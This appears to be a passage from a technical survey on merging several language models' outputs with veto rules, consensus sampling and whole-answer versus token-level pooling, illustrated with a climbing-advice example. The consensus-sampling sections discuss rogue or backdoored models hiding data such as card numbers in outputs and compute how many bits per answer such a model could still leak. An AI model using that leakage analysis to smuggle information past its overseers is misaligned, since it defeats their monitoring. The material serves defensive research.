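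A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive, so the veto is a matter of degree. Suppose model C's probability for GO fell a hundredfold, from .01 to .0001, and the difference went to STOP. The combined probability of GO would fall from .176 to .044 in the equal-weight logarithmic pool, from .072 to .0008 in the product of experts, and from .036 to .0004 under the minimum.

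In practice, many systems cut off each model's least likely tokens, since these are often mistakes. Nucleus sampling, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a set level, such as 95%, and gives the rest a probability of zero. If a system does this to each model before merging, every cut becomes an absolute veto under the product or the minimum. Treating the four climbing answers as single tokens, the result depends heavily on the level:

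| Probability kept | A and B keep | C keeps | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | GO, GUIDE, TRAIN | STOP, TRAIN, GUIDE | GUIDE, TRAIN |
| 90% | GO, GUIDE, TRAIN | STOP, TRAIN | TRAIN |
| 70% | GO, GUIDE | STOP | none |

The percentage setting is meant to filter out typing errors, but it also determines what advice the climber gets, if any. At 95%, the product of experts gives GUIDE .59 and TRAIN .41. At 90%, it always returns TRAIN. At 70%, no answer survives, so the system has to abstain, meaning it returns nothing because the models don't agree enough.

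Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Defense via Consensus*. They merge models trained on data from different suppliers, hoping to keep what the data have in common and drop anything harmful that comes from only one supplier. One test used commercial models whose providers reveal only a short list of likely next tokens, five for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and up to twenty for Kimi K2.6. The researchers prompted one copy of each model with a mild preference for pandas and another with a mild preference for eagles, then asked for a favourite animal. The minimum rule abstained on 61 of 200 attempts with GPT-3.5 and 44 of 200 with Kimi, because the two copies' lists had no token in common. With a strongly worded preference, it abstained on three quarters of GPT-3.5's attempts. Models conditioned on firmly opposed values would probably often produce lists with no shared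 token.

Their alternative compares each model's probability for a token with the reference model's. If every model raises the probability, the rule uses the smallest rise, and if every model lowers it, the rule uses the smallest fall. Otherwise, the token keeps its reference probability. The rule then rescales the results to sum to one. It abstained on only 20 attempts with GPT-3.5 and one with Kimi, and it still removed nearly all of both animal preferences. With the invented reference model for the climbing example, it gives GUIDE .43, TRAIN .27, GO .24 and STOP .06.

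Requiring unanimity protects the reference model, just as in politics it protects whatever is already in place. C raised STOP from .05 to .77, but A and B left it unchanged, so STOP goes back to .05 before rescaling. This is sensible when the reference model is harmless and the suspected changes came later. But when the dispute is about values, it lets whoever trained the reference model settle every disagreement.

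### Vetoes in proportion to size

Giving every model an unlimited veto can cause deadlock. If each climbing model could veto any answer it gave less than .15, A and B would veto STOP, C would veto the other three, and no answer would be left.

Social choice theorists have looked for veto rules that protect minorities but always leave at least one option. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces the idea to a 1978 procedure by the economist Dennis Mueller. Each voter makes one proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. Each voter in turn then strikes out the remaining option they like least. One option survives, and no voter ends up with their worst one. The procedure fits the climbing example, which has three voters and four options. Whatever the order, A and B strike out STOP and TRAIN, C strikes out GO, and GUIDE survives.

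Mueller's procedure needs exactly one more option than voters, and the order of the turns can affect the outcome. In 1981 Hervé Moulin removed both restrictions by giving vetoes to groups. With $n$ voters and $m$ options, a group $T$ can veto

$$v(T) = \left\lceil \frac{m|T|}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

options, which is the largest whole number below its proportional share. The group blocks option $c$ if all its members prefer every option in some set $B$ to $c$, and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside $B$, so that $m - |B| \le v(T)$. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

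Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with 100 people. Sixty rank three options in the order a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects a. Under Moulin's rule, the forty have one veto and use it on a, which they all rank last. The whole group has two vetoes and also blocks c, because everyone prefers b to c, which leaves b. If the options are meeting times, b is probably right, since most people can attend. If they are presidential candidates, a may be better, because 60% of the public would constantly oppose b. The case for a veto depends on how bad the outcome would be for the people who oppose it.

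For generated text, the set of options is practically endless, so counting them makes no sense. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, count probability instead. They assume a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over possible statements, such as the output of a language model. A group blocks a statement if its members all prefer some set of statements $S$ to it, and

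$$\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

where $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(S)$ is the total probability of $S$. A group with 30% of the people can therefore block a statement if it prefers more than 70% of what the generator produces. Suppose that a generator writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If the minority is more than 1% of the people, it can block the insult. Under the Schulze rule, the head-to-head voting method used by the Habermas Machine, the insult could win if a slight majority preferred it.

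Whoever chooses the generator has a lot of influence over which answer survives. If the generator produces the four climbing answers equally often, only GUIDE survives, as under Moulin's original rule. If it produces GO 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, only GO survives. C prefers the other three answers to GO but can't block it, because they have only 60% of the probability and a third of the voters needs more than two thirds to block an answer. A and B can block every answer except GO. Chooi and colleagues recognise that people must broadly accept the distribution, and suggest using a fairly neutral base model or drawing each statement from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen person.

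One experiment compared several rules on six political topics, with 100 simulated people and 100 statements per topic. Each rule had access to a random 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The score was the smallest margin that had to be added to the blocking condition so that no group could block the chosen statement, so zero is best. On abortion, a veto rule averaged .0008, the Borda count .0075 and the Schulze rule .0108. Plurality, which chooses the statement with the most first places, averaged .0865, worse than a random statement at .0609. The veto rule's win is unsurprising because the score measures what that rule is designed to achieve. The plurality result is more interesting because many systems combine sampled answers that way.

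Language models that wrote their own compromise did reasonably well when the simulated population was varied, but much worse when it was all conservative. On abortion, even a model with descriptions of the 20 sampled people averaged .1065, compared with .0013 for the veto rule (lower is better). Having a model write something that sounds moderate is therefore a poor substitute for checking what a particular group would accept.

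Developers can also adjust how much the rule protects minorities. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a family of rules in which an option is harder to block when more voters rank it in their top $k$. Raising $k$ shifts the rule from favouring majorities to protecting minorities. In the climbing example, $k=1$ leaves only GO, $k=2$ leaves GO and GUIDE, and $k=3$ or 4 leaves only GUIDE. At $k=1$, an option can survive even though everyone prefers another surviving option. Rossi fixes this by adding a small amount to every option's weight.

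### Consensus sampling

Vetoes can also guard against a model that someone has tampered with. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output. For example, a rogue model could hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture in a way that is provably undetectable from the picture alone. Comparing the models' probabilities can still reveal the tampering, because the rogue model gives its picture a far higher probability than the other models do.

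Their method, consensus sampling, combines $k$ models. The developer sets $s$, the number of models assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are, and $R$, the maximum number of attempts. The system then does the following:

1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and draws an output $y$ from it.
2. It accepts $y$ with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, where $g(y)$ is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give $y$, and $f(y)$ is the average of all $k$.
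3. If it rejects $y$, it starts again. After $R$ rejections, it abstains.

The proof of safety takes only a few lines. A single round draws $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and accepts it with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so it returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$. Over $R$ rounds, the probability $q(y)$ of returning $y$ is at most $R\,g(y)$. Now take any $s$ models and call the set $S$. Since $g(y)$ averages the $s$ lowest probabilities, it can't exceed the average over $S$. Adding up over all the outputs in an unsafe set $U$ gives

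$$q(U) \le R \sum_{y \in U} g(y) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)$$

This holds for every choice of $S$, including the $s$ safest models, so the risk is at most $R$ times their average risk, however risky the others are. The proof works for any set of outputs, so nobody needs to define $U$ in advance.

In the climbing example, the probabilities among returned answers are:

| Models assumed safe | GO | GUIDE | TRAIN | STOP | Chance that a round fails |
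|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=3$ | .257 | .260 | .193 | .290 | 0 |
| $s=2$ | .305 | .336 | .281 | .078 | .36 |
| $s=1$ | .036 | .286 | .500 | .179 | .72 |

This method is linear pooling when $s=3$ and the normalised minimum plus abstention when $s=1$. With $s=2$, the probability of STOP falls from .290 to .078, because the system accepts STOP only 17% of the time when it is drawn. The chance of abstention falls to 1.7% with four rounds.

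The chance of abstention is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z = \sum_y g(y)$ is the chance that a round succeeds. Abstention is unlikely only if the safe models overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. The overlap of a set of models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any model in the set gives. Suppose that a majority of the $k$ models are safe, and take any $k-s+1$ of the safe ones. For each output, at least one of these is among the $s$ models that give it the lowest probabilities, so the $s$-th lowest probability is at least the lowest in this set. $Z$ is therefore at least the set's overlap divided by $s$. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by .2, the chance of abstention is at most $.9^R$. Ten rounds lower that limit to 35%, but raise the limit on risk to ten times the safe models' average risk.

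For long answers, overlap can be tiny even between harmless models, since small differences in style add up. Narang and colleagues used consensus sampling as a baseline in a test with four models, some of which had learned bad medical advice. With $s=1$, it returned 321 to 326 of 360 short answers in a classification task, but only one or two of 80 medical answers. When three of the four models were harmless and $s$ was 3, it returned 78 medical answers, one of them bad. The method can therefore work well on longer text if the safe models are similar and the developer correctly assumes how many there are.

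### From copyright to hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues adapted their method from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. That work splits the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, trains a model on each half, and merges them with the minimum:

$$p(y) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y), q_2(y)\}}{Z}$$

For any copyrighted work, one of the two models was not trained on it. The merged probability of any output is at most $1/Z$ times that model's probability, where $Z$ is the overlap between the two models. If the overlap is one half, the merged model is at most twice as likely to reproduce the work as a model that had no access to it. If each model reproduces its own memorised work half the time and otherwise produces text that the other is equally likely to produce, taking the minimum removes both memorised works.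 Vyas and colleagues also use the logarithmic pool, which removes both works in this example too, although its guarantee is weaker in general.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this guarantee and still let someone copy a work word for word, for example through a series of prompts. Consensus sampling similarly limits leaks only per answer. One can simulate it by drawing $R$ candidates from the safe models alone and letting the rogue models influence only which candidate to return, or whether to return none. There are $R+1$ possible outcomes, so a rogue model can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer, or about 2.3 bits when $R=4$. Leaking a 20-digit number, which takes 67 bits, would then need at least 29 answers, which isn't many for a popular chatbot.

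In a small experiment with 30 image prompts, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary sources with one that hid a number in every picture. Because one of the three sources was rogue, picking a source at random was unsafe a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and abstention fell from 37% with one round to 23%, 10% and 0% with two, three and four. This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the rogue source put all its probability on a single picture. Here the formula predicts that half of all rounds will fail, which is consistent with the results given only 30 prompts. The experiment showed that the method runs as intended on a real image model, but it didn't test whether independently built models would overlap enough.

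*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. After $R$ rejections, it takes up to $s$ rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one whose $k-s$ highest model probabilities have the largest sum. In simulations, the original returned a safe model's answer in 13% of attempts and the variant in 77%. Much of the difference comes from counting abstentions as failures, because the original abstained 76% of the time on average. Among the answers it did return, about 52% came from a safe model. The unsafe models were safe models with altered probabilities, and the results measure which model an answer came from, not whether the answer was harmful.

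The variant's limit on risk has an extra term, equal to $(1-Z)^R$ times the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. If the models hardly overlap, this term can be close to one, so the guarantee disappears in the cases where the original would have abstained. In the climbing example with $s=2$ and one round, the variant returns the first draw, which is linear pooling, and STOP's probability returns to .290. With two rounds it is .183. Abstention is part of what made the original safe, and a system that always answers has to return some outputs that the models dispute.

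### A rogue model or a sincere minority

In the copyright case, any text that only one model would write is suspect. But when developers combine models because their values differ, such text may be the reason for including that model. Model C might give STOP .77 because someone has sabotaged it, or because it is the only model that gives enough weight to the danger. Consensus sampling uses only the probabilities, which are the same in both cases, so it suppresses STOP in both. Any rule that limits one model's influence based only on its probabilities will limit an unsabotaged model that disagrees with the others as much as a sabotaged one.

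With $s=2$, the method also makes the riskiest advice more likely, raising GO from .257 under linear pooling to .305. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee is useful only if at least $s$ models rarely produce the harmful output. Here only C rarely produces GO, giving it a probability of .01, while A and B each give it .38, so the two lowest probabilities average .195. Setting $s=1$ reduces GO to .036, but then 72% of rounds fail and any single model can force the system to abstain.

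Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard the best answer, because the only model to favour it could also be the malicious one. That seems reasonable for code with a possible hidden flaw, since another correct program will usually do as well. But when the discarded answer reflects a minority's values, there may be no substitute. Narang and colleagues propose a softer rule, the quorum, which scores each token by the $q$-th highest probability that any model gives it. When three of four models had learned to end their answers with a joke, the minimum produced no jokes in 128 attempts and a quorum of three produced 104. But as the number of models trained on bad medical advice rose from one to three out of four, the same quorum gave bad advice in 1, 13 and then 36 of 80 answers. For the climbing models, a quorum of two out of three reproduces A's distribution exactly, as if C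 were absent.

Agreement is better evidence on factual questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families answer test questions and accepted an answer only when all four agreed. On a standard set of mathematics problems, they agreed on 85% of questions and were right on 99.5% of those, compared with 95.6% accuracy over all questions. On two harder tests of general and scientific knowledge, unanimous answers were right only 70% and 77% of the time, because the models shared mistakes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied a system in which models discuss medical questions until they agree, and found their final agreement nearly useless for detecting errors. When a right consensus was paired with a wrong one, the degree of agreement identified the right one 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A score based on how the agreement had formed identified it 70% of the time.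 If unanimity is this unreliable on medical facts, it can hardly establish that a disputed value judgement is correct.

Counting abstention as safe is a value judgement. In the climbing system with $s=2$ and a single round, the system returns STOP 5% of the time and abstains 36% of the time. If the climber treats abstention as a warning, C's advice reaches them 41% of the time, more often than under linear pooling. If the climber assumes a technical fault and climbs anyway, C loses influence. Abstention can therefore favour either side, and the guarantee doesn't measure this effect.

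### Vetoes and missed agreements

A veto can only reject what someone has proposed. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) studied how much this limit matters. A language model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them made a final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a fixed fallback payoff.

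In 12 games with conflicting interests, GPT-4.1 chose among eight plans, exactly one of which would have benefited everyone. Each game had two versions, one of which also showed the proposer the other representatives' messages. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto therefore prevented harm, but the other 22 negotiations ended in deadlock even though a plan that would have benefited everyone was available.

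To find the cause, Ali ran 60 simpler games with a Qwen model that required a unanimous vote. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, and the proposer's favourite plan hurt one group. That group's representative could publicly request a plan before the proposer made an offer. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative voted it down.

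In all 60 games, the representative at risk asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but the proposer usually ignored the request, and only six games ended in such a deal. In a parallel run of the same games, showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of such deals to 31. Across both runs, voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the representative at risk rejected all 83 that would have hurt it. The voting record alone would make this representative look like the obstacle, because it leaves out the requests for a compromise.

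Even the better result is modest, since choosing a plan at random would have put a mutually beneficial deal to the vote half the time, and adopting the request would have done so every time. The games also had known payoffs, a short list of plans and the same model in every role. The finding is still relevant to merging rules, because they also depend on where their candidates come from. In consensus sampling, every candidate comes from one model writing what it would have written alone, and C produces GUIDE in only 8% of its draws. A system that prompted each model for an answer the others could accept might abstain less often without weakening any model's veto.

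### Values that are not for trading

The constraints proposed in *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* work like floors, but only for selected values. The idea comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems to stay within set safety limits. In terms of utilities, the system would return

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_i w_i u_i(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_j(y) \ge c_j \text{ for every constraint } j$$

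Users can change the weights $w_i$, but not the limits $c_j$. Limits suit some values better than very large weights do, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite weight. For example, a response that gives instructions for building a bomb should be ruled out however helpful it is.

But choosing a limit often involves the trade-off that the constraint was supposed to rule out. If the climbing system requires an answer to get at least .05 from C, it removes GO. A limit of .10 also removes GUIDE, and a limit of .15 leaves only STOP, so neither the autonomy models nor the user's weights affect the result. The developer has then weighed safety against autonomy once for everybody, instead of each user doing it for themselves. Constraints can also conflict. If autonomy has a limit of .10 as well, only TRAIN remains, and if both limits are .15, no answer remains.

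Whoever draws up the list of constraints therefore has more power than whoever sets the weights. At present, the developer usually draws up the list. People who care most about autonomy could reasonably object to a list that includes safety but not the right to take one's own risks. The proportional veto core doesn't need such a list, since it gives every group some veto power without ranking their reasons. But this power is limited, so a small group can't be sure of blocking everything that would seriously harm it.

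It seems better to base a constraint on who could be harmed than on how important a value sounds. Climbers can accept danger to themselves, which is a reason to let them weigh their safety against their freedom. But they can't accept it for the volunteers who would have to rescue them and who take no part in the conversation. A limit on the danger to volunteers is therefore easier to justify than a limit on the danger to the climber.

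## Combining token by token or over whole answers

People care about whole answers, but most systems that merge models as they write combine probabilities one token at a time, as Chan and colleagues point out. A limit on the danger to volunteers makes sense for a complete answer but not for the word "You", and the other rules have the same difficulty. Applying a rule at every token can give a very different result from applying it once to whole answers.

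### One rule at two scales

Suppose an autonomy model and a safety model answer the climbing question in two steps. Both start with "You should" 60% of the time and "Hire" 40% of the time. After "You should", the autonomy model continues with "go" 95% of the time and "wait" 5% of the time, and the safety model does the reverse. After "Hire", both continue with "a guide" 90% of the time and "an instructor" 10% of the time.

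If the system multiplies the probabilities at each step, "You should" gets .6 × .6 = .36 and "Hire" gets .4 × .4 = .16. After rescaling, 69% of answers start with "You should". If the system multiplies the probabilities of whole answers instead, "You should go" gets .57 × .03 = .0171, and so does "You should wait". "Hire a guide" gets .36 × .36 = .1296 and "Hire an instructor" gets .0016. After rescaling, 79% of answers start with "Hire".

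The difference arises because the token-level rule rescales the products at every step. After "You should", the products for "go" and "wait" are both .0475. The token-level rule rescales them to .5 each, as it would if both models had given each word .5. The two products add up to .095, while the products after "Hire" add up to .82. The whole-answer rule keeps these totals, which gives .36 × .095 = .034 for "You should" and .16 × .82 = .131 for "Hire". The token-level rule discards them, so it favours openings to which both models give high probability, however much their probabilities differ for what comes next.

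Logarithmic pooling and the minimum have the same problem:

| Rule | You should go | You should wait | Hire a guide | Hire an instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, each token | .346 | .346 | .304 | .004 |
| Product, whole answers | .103 | .103 | .784 | .010 |
| Logarithmic pool, each token | .300 | .300 | .360 | .040 |
| Logarithmic pool, whole answers | .198 | .198 | .544 | .060 |
| Minimum, each token | .300 | .300 | .360 | .040 |
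| Minimum, whole answers | .065 | .065 | .783 | .087 |

The minimum is supposed to stop an answer from becoming much more likely than any one model makes it. The safety model gives "You should go" a probability of .03. Applying the minimum to whole answers roughly doubles that probability, but applying it token by token multiplies it by ten. So a guarantee proved for whole answers may not hold when a system applies the rule at each token.

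*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same shortcut in reinforcement learning, where a system combines policies learned for separate tasks. Each policy's estimate of an action's value assumes that the same policy will choose the later actions. Averaging the estimates therefore assumes that both policies can get their best results at once, which overestimates the value of actions that lead to a conflict between them. The paper proves that subtracting a term based on the policies' future divergence corrects the overestimate exactly. For the equal-weight logarithmic pool in the climbing example, the correction multiplies the score of "You should" by $2\sqrt{.95 \times .05} = .44$ and leaves "Hire" unchanged. The scores become .26 and .40, so "Hire" gets 60%, as it does over whole answers.

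According to *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), the overestimate can't exceed the divergence between the policies. But if two different policies each always take a single action, their divergence is infinite, so this bound doesn't limit the overestimate. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the error grows with the number of steps ahead. So the error is likely to be worst for long answers from models with firmly opposed values.

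The logarithmic pool matches the ideal model for the average reward only if the system pools whole answers. Multi-objective decoding works token by token, which weakens the utilitarian argument for averaging logits. In the example, multi-objective decoding would start with "You should", although the ideal model would start with "Hire" 60% of the time.

### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the predictions, hoping to get physicists who were also authors. They generated 200 completions with a search guided by the token-level product, and scored each completion by both that product and the product of the two whole-string probabilities.

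As a check, they asked the same model for the combination directly, with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores correlated at .958 with the probabilities under this prompt. The token-level scores correlated at .090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both methods gave low scores to names that fit only one prompt, such as James Baldwin. The token-level product also overrated vague phrases such as "a great guy" and underrated real answers such as "Carl Sagan". Words like "a" and "my" are likely openings under both prompts, so they score well at the first step, even if the prompts lead to different continuations.

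The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The search kept completions with high token-level scores, so those scores probably varied less than they would in a random sample, which tends to lower a correlation. The test also used only one pair of prompts and one old model. Still, the mechanism is the same as in the two-step example, and it is worrying for value-conditioned models. A system meant to find common ground could instead produce openings that sound agreeable and put off the disagreement until later in the answer.

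### Sequential Monte Carlo

Scoring every possible whole answer is impossible, since there are infinitely many. Chan and colleagues approximate the whole-answer distribution with sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method that works on several partial texts at once:

1. It extends each partial text by one token, drawn from the token-level pool.
2. It multiplies each text's weight by the total that rescaling would otherwise have discarded.
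3. When a few texts hold most of the weight, it draws a new set of the same size from the old one, in proportion to the weights and with repeats allowed. It then makes the weights equal and continues.

With ten partial texts in the climbing example, about seven would start with "You should" and three with "Hire". The first step gives them all the same weight. The second step multiplies the weights of the seven by .095 and those of the three by .82. The three "Hire" texts then have 79% of the total weight, the same share as when combining over whole answers. If the method then resamples, about eight of the ten texts will start with "Hire".

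Resampling matters because weights become very uneven over a long text. Chan and colleagues cite a result that, without resampling, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. In the two-step example, the divergence is about 0.5. If twenty sentences each repeated this pattern independently, it would be about 10, and the method would need on the order of $e^{10}$, or 22,000, samples. Resampling after each sentence shifts computation to the partial texts with higher weights before the weights become too uneven.

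The method still has limits, because the weights can only reflect a disagreement once it appears in the text, and by then the better openings may be gone. If the token-level pool gives the best opening a probability of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of ten texts starts with it, and reweighting can't add one that does. The result does converge to the true whole-answer distribution as the number of texts grows. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the approximation stopped improving noticeably at about 10 to 25 texts, and better approximations tended to go with higher accuracy for the product and the minimum.

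The main drawback is the extra time. On a task of writing structured data files, one Llama model took an average of 0.33 seconds per answer. Merging two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 texts and 19.54 with 75. With 10 texts, the correction therefore takes a bit more than twice as long as ordinary merging, which seems acceptable for important questions.

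Models that split text into different tokens are much harder to combine. *When to Ensemble* (2025) gives the example of a model that treats "Sofia" as one token. If another model contributes "So", the first model has to continue from a fragment it would not normally see, which makes its next prediction unreliable. A low probability at that point reflects how the word was split rather than how well it fits. The paper proposes combining predictions only at suitable positions. Chan and colleagues instead convert every model's predictions to bytes, the small units that computers use to store characters. This avoids the problem, but with 10 texts, each answer takes between 76 and 155 seconds.

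### Drawing a new model for every token

Linear pooling gives the same result at both scales in the two-step example only because both models assign the same probabilities to the openings. In general, it too can give different results at the two scales. As Dütting and colleagues note, averaging at each token amounts to picking a new model at random for every token instead of one model for the whole answer, so one model may finish a sentence that another began.

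They tested this with two prompts for one-sentence advertisements, one for the fictional "Gamma Hotel" and one for the fictional "Beta Resort". With equal weights, the token-level linear pool mixed the two names and advertised the "Gamma Resort". When they lowered Gamma's weight to 0.45, it advertised the "Beta Hotel". The logarithmic pool produced no such mixtures at the seven intermediate weights they tried, although they report only one advertisement for each weight.

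Suppose the first model picks "Gamma" over "Beta" 90% of the time and then picks "Hotel" over "Resort" 90% of the time, whichever word came first. The second model has the opposite preferences. If the system picks one model for the whole name, 18% of names are mixtures such as "Gamma Resort", because each model sometimes produces one by itself. If the system averages the models' probabilities at each token, 50% are mixtures. A mixture could be dangerous in advice. One model might write "Go alone and carry your own rope" and another "Hire a guide and leave the rope to them", and switching between them could produce "Go alone and leave the rope to them".

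The correction is much easier here than for the product. After each token, the system can multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model gave that token. After "Gamma", the first model has .9 of the weight and the second has .1, so "Hotel" gets .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82, the same as when averaging whole names. The system could also pick one model at the start.

But switching between models is sometimes useful. When Dütting and colleagues combined advertisements for an airline and a resort, the token-level linear pool produced joint advertisements in which the airline flew customers to the resort. Each prompt had asked for text that combines two advertisements, which probably helped. A single model with only one brand in its prompt would probably not have mentioned the other. Averaging whole answers preserves each answer's coherence, but it rules out compromises that none of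 the models would write alone.

Dütting and colleagues defend the token-level approach by arguing that language models don't plan ahead and express preferences only about the next token. This defence is weak for models trained on rewards, because after ideal training a token's probability already reflects the expected value of the rest of the answer. But that value is calculated as if the same model will write the rest, which isn't the case when models are combined token by token.

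### Majorities that contradict themselves

Philosophers and legal scholars have studied a similar problem in committees. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Its three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
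| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee believes that a different two of these conditions hold, so each condition has majority support, yet all three employees, not just a majority, reject the sacrifice.

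List and Pettit prove that other methods besides majority voting have this problem. They consider methods that accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all people equally, and decide each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. No such method always gives group judgements that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

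The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, but averaging probabilities at each step can also produce contradictions. Suppose three models write the court's findings in order, and each assigns probability 1 to a different judge's findings, regardless of the text so far. If the system picks one model to write the whole judgment, the result is always consistent. If it samples each finding from the average of the models' probabilities, 13 in 27 judgments (48%) will contain a contradiction on average.

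Real language models do respond to the text so far, so the order of the findings matters. If the text already includes findings of a valid contract and a breach, all three models will probably continue with "liable", although two of them would have reached the opposite verdict alone. If the verdict comes first, the majority verdict is "not liable". Once the text also includes a finding that the contract was valid, the only consistent continuation is that there was no breach, although two of the three models would have found one alone. A prompt that asks for reasons before the answer can therefore reverse the verdict.

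List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies sequences of decisions in which earlier ones constrain later ones and the order can affect the outcome. He finds that people can exploit this by arranging the agenda or voting strategically. When models are merged, whoever writes the answer template sets that agenda.

List and Pettit's ways of avoiding inconsistent group judgments correspond to familiar ways of combining models. A group can let one person decide everything, just as a system can pick one model for the whole answer. It can give some propositions priority and derive the rest from them, as a system does when it settles the reasons first. Or it can accept only propositions with very strong support and leave the others open, which resembles abstention. With $k$ propositions, requiring more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes guarantees consistency.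 For three judges and three propositions, that already means unanimity, and a long answer contains many more than three claims, so its threshold would be even higher.

### Hedging

Blair and Larson expect greedy maximin to hedge by choosing vague words. In the two-step example, it starts with "You should" because the lowest probability any model gives that opening is .6, compared with .4 for "Hire". But every complete answer that starts with "You should" has a lowest probability of .03. A system that looks two steps ahead would find "Hire a guide", whose lowest probability is .36, twelve times as high.

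The tests don't measure hedging directly, and their lookahead is short. The first test considered two tokens at each of four steps, which gives 16 continuations. Four steps are too few to reach a disagreement in the next sentence, and each further step doubles the number of continuations.

Judging whole answers won't necessarily prevent vagueness either. Blair and Larson also generated statements on behalf of 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county. Beam search had the best worst-case perplexity, at 3.29. Its statement listed broad needs such as housing, public transport and mental health, and called for an inclusive community. The prompted Habermas Machine scored far worse, at 14.08, but its statement included more specific proposals, such as traffic cameras and protection for renters. This was a single run, and beam search optimised the measure used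 to judge it. But specific proposals are harder to predict, so any rule based on the lowest probability will tend to penalise them, even when it scores the whole text.

### Who sets the agenda

Working with blocks of several tokens is a compromise between combining token by token and combining whole answers. If there are two choices for each token, but the system offers only two versions of each five-token block, the number of possible 50-token statements falls from about $10^{15}$ to 1,024. This can exclude a statement that everyone values, which is why Blair and Larson's theorem puts no limit on the loss of Nash welfare.

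This loss comes from offering only two combinations of five tokens for each block, not from grouping tokens by itself. If the system offered all 32 combinations, it could still produce every statement. With only two, the statements it can produce depend on who or what chooses them.

Blair and Larson compare the blocks to eligibility in an election, where people judge the result against the candidates who ran, not everyone who could have. The comparison makes the restriction seem less harmful than it is, because a popular person left off the ballot can complain or campaign, but nobody will notice that a sentence the system never generated is missing.

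In the climbing example, the choice of which answers to propose can greatly change the result. If the invented reference model proposes only its two most probable answers, GUIDE and TRAIN, the Nash lottery returns GUIDE 99% of the time. Model C's expected utility is then .08, and A and B each get .35. Adding GO to the list changes nothing, but adding STOP produces the earlier lottery of 69% GUIDE and 31% STOP, which raises C to .295 and lowers A and B to .257. Both lotteries are in the core relative to the answers proposed, so the fairness guarantee holds even when the list leaves out C's favourite answer, STOP.

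Blair and Larson criticise earlier systems for handing control of the agenda to a language model, which decides how to interpret a broad instruction to be fair. Their own method chooses tokens more transparently, but a language model, called the reference model, still proposes them. In their experiments, they showed this model everyone's opinions first, which should help, because a reference model that has seen only the question will mostly propose what was common in its training data.

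With longer blocks, the merging rule has more information about where each choice leads, but it makes fewer choices and leaves more of the writing to the proposal model. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding got its best results with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens, though the best length may vary by task. The number of proposals also matters, because a block that the reference model writes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing among 16 samples.

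Sequential Monte Carlo depends less on the proposals, because its weights correct for them, and adding more partial texts gradually removes the proposals' influence. For methods that choose from a fixed list, a developer could let every value-conditioned model add its own answers. C would then almost certainly add STOP, which the reference model ranks last. This wouldn't guarantee a good compromise, since a model writing alone may never produce one, but no party's favourite answer would be missing just because the reference model gave it a low probability.

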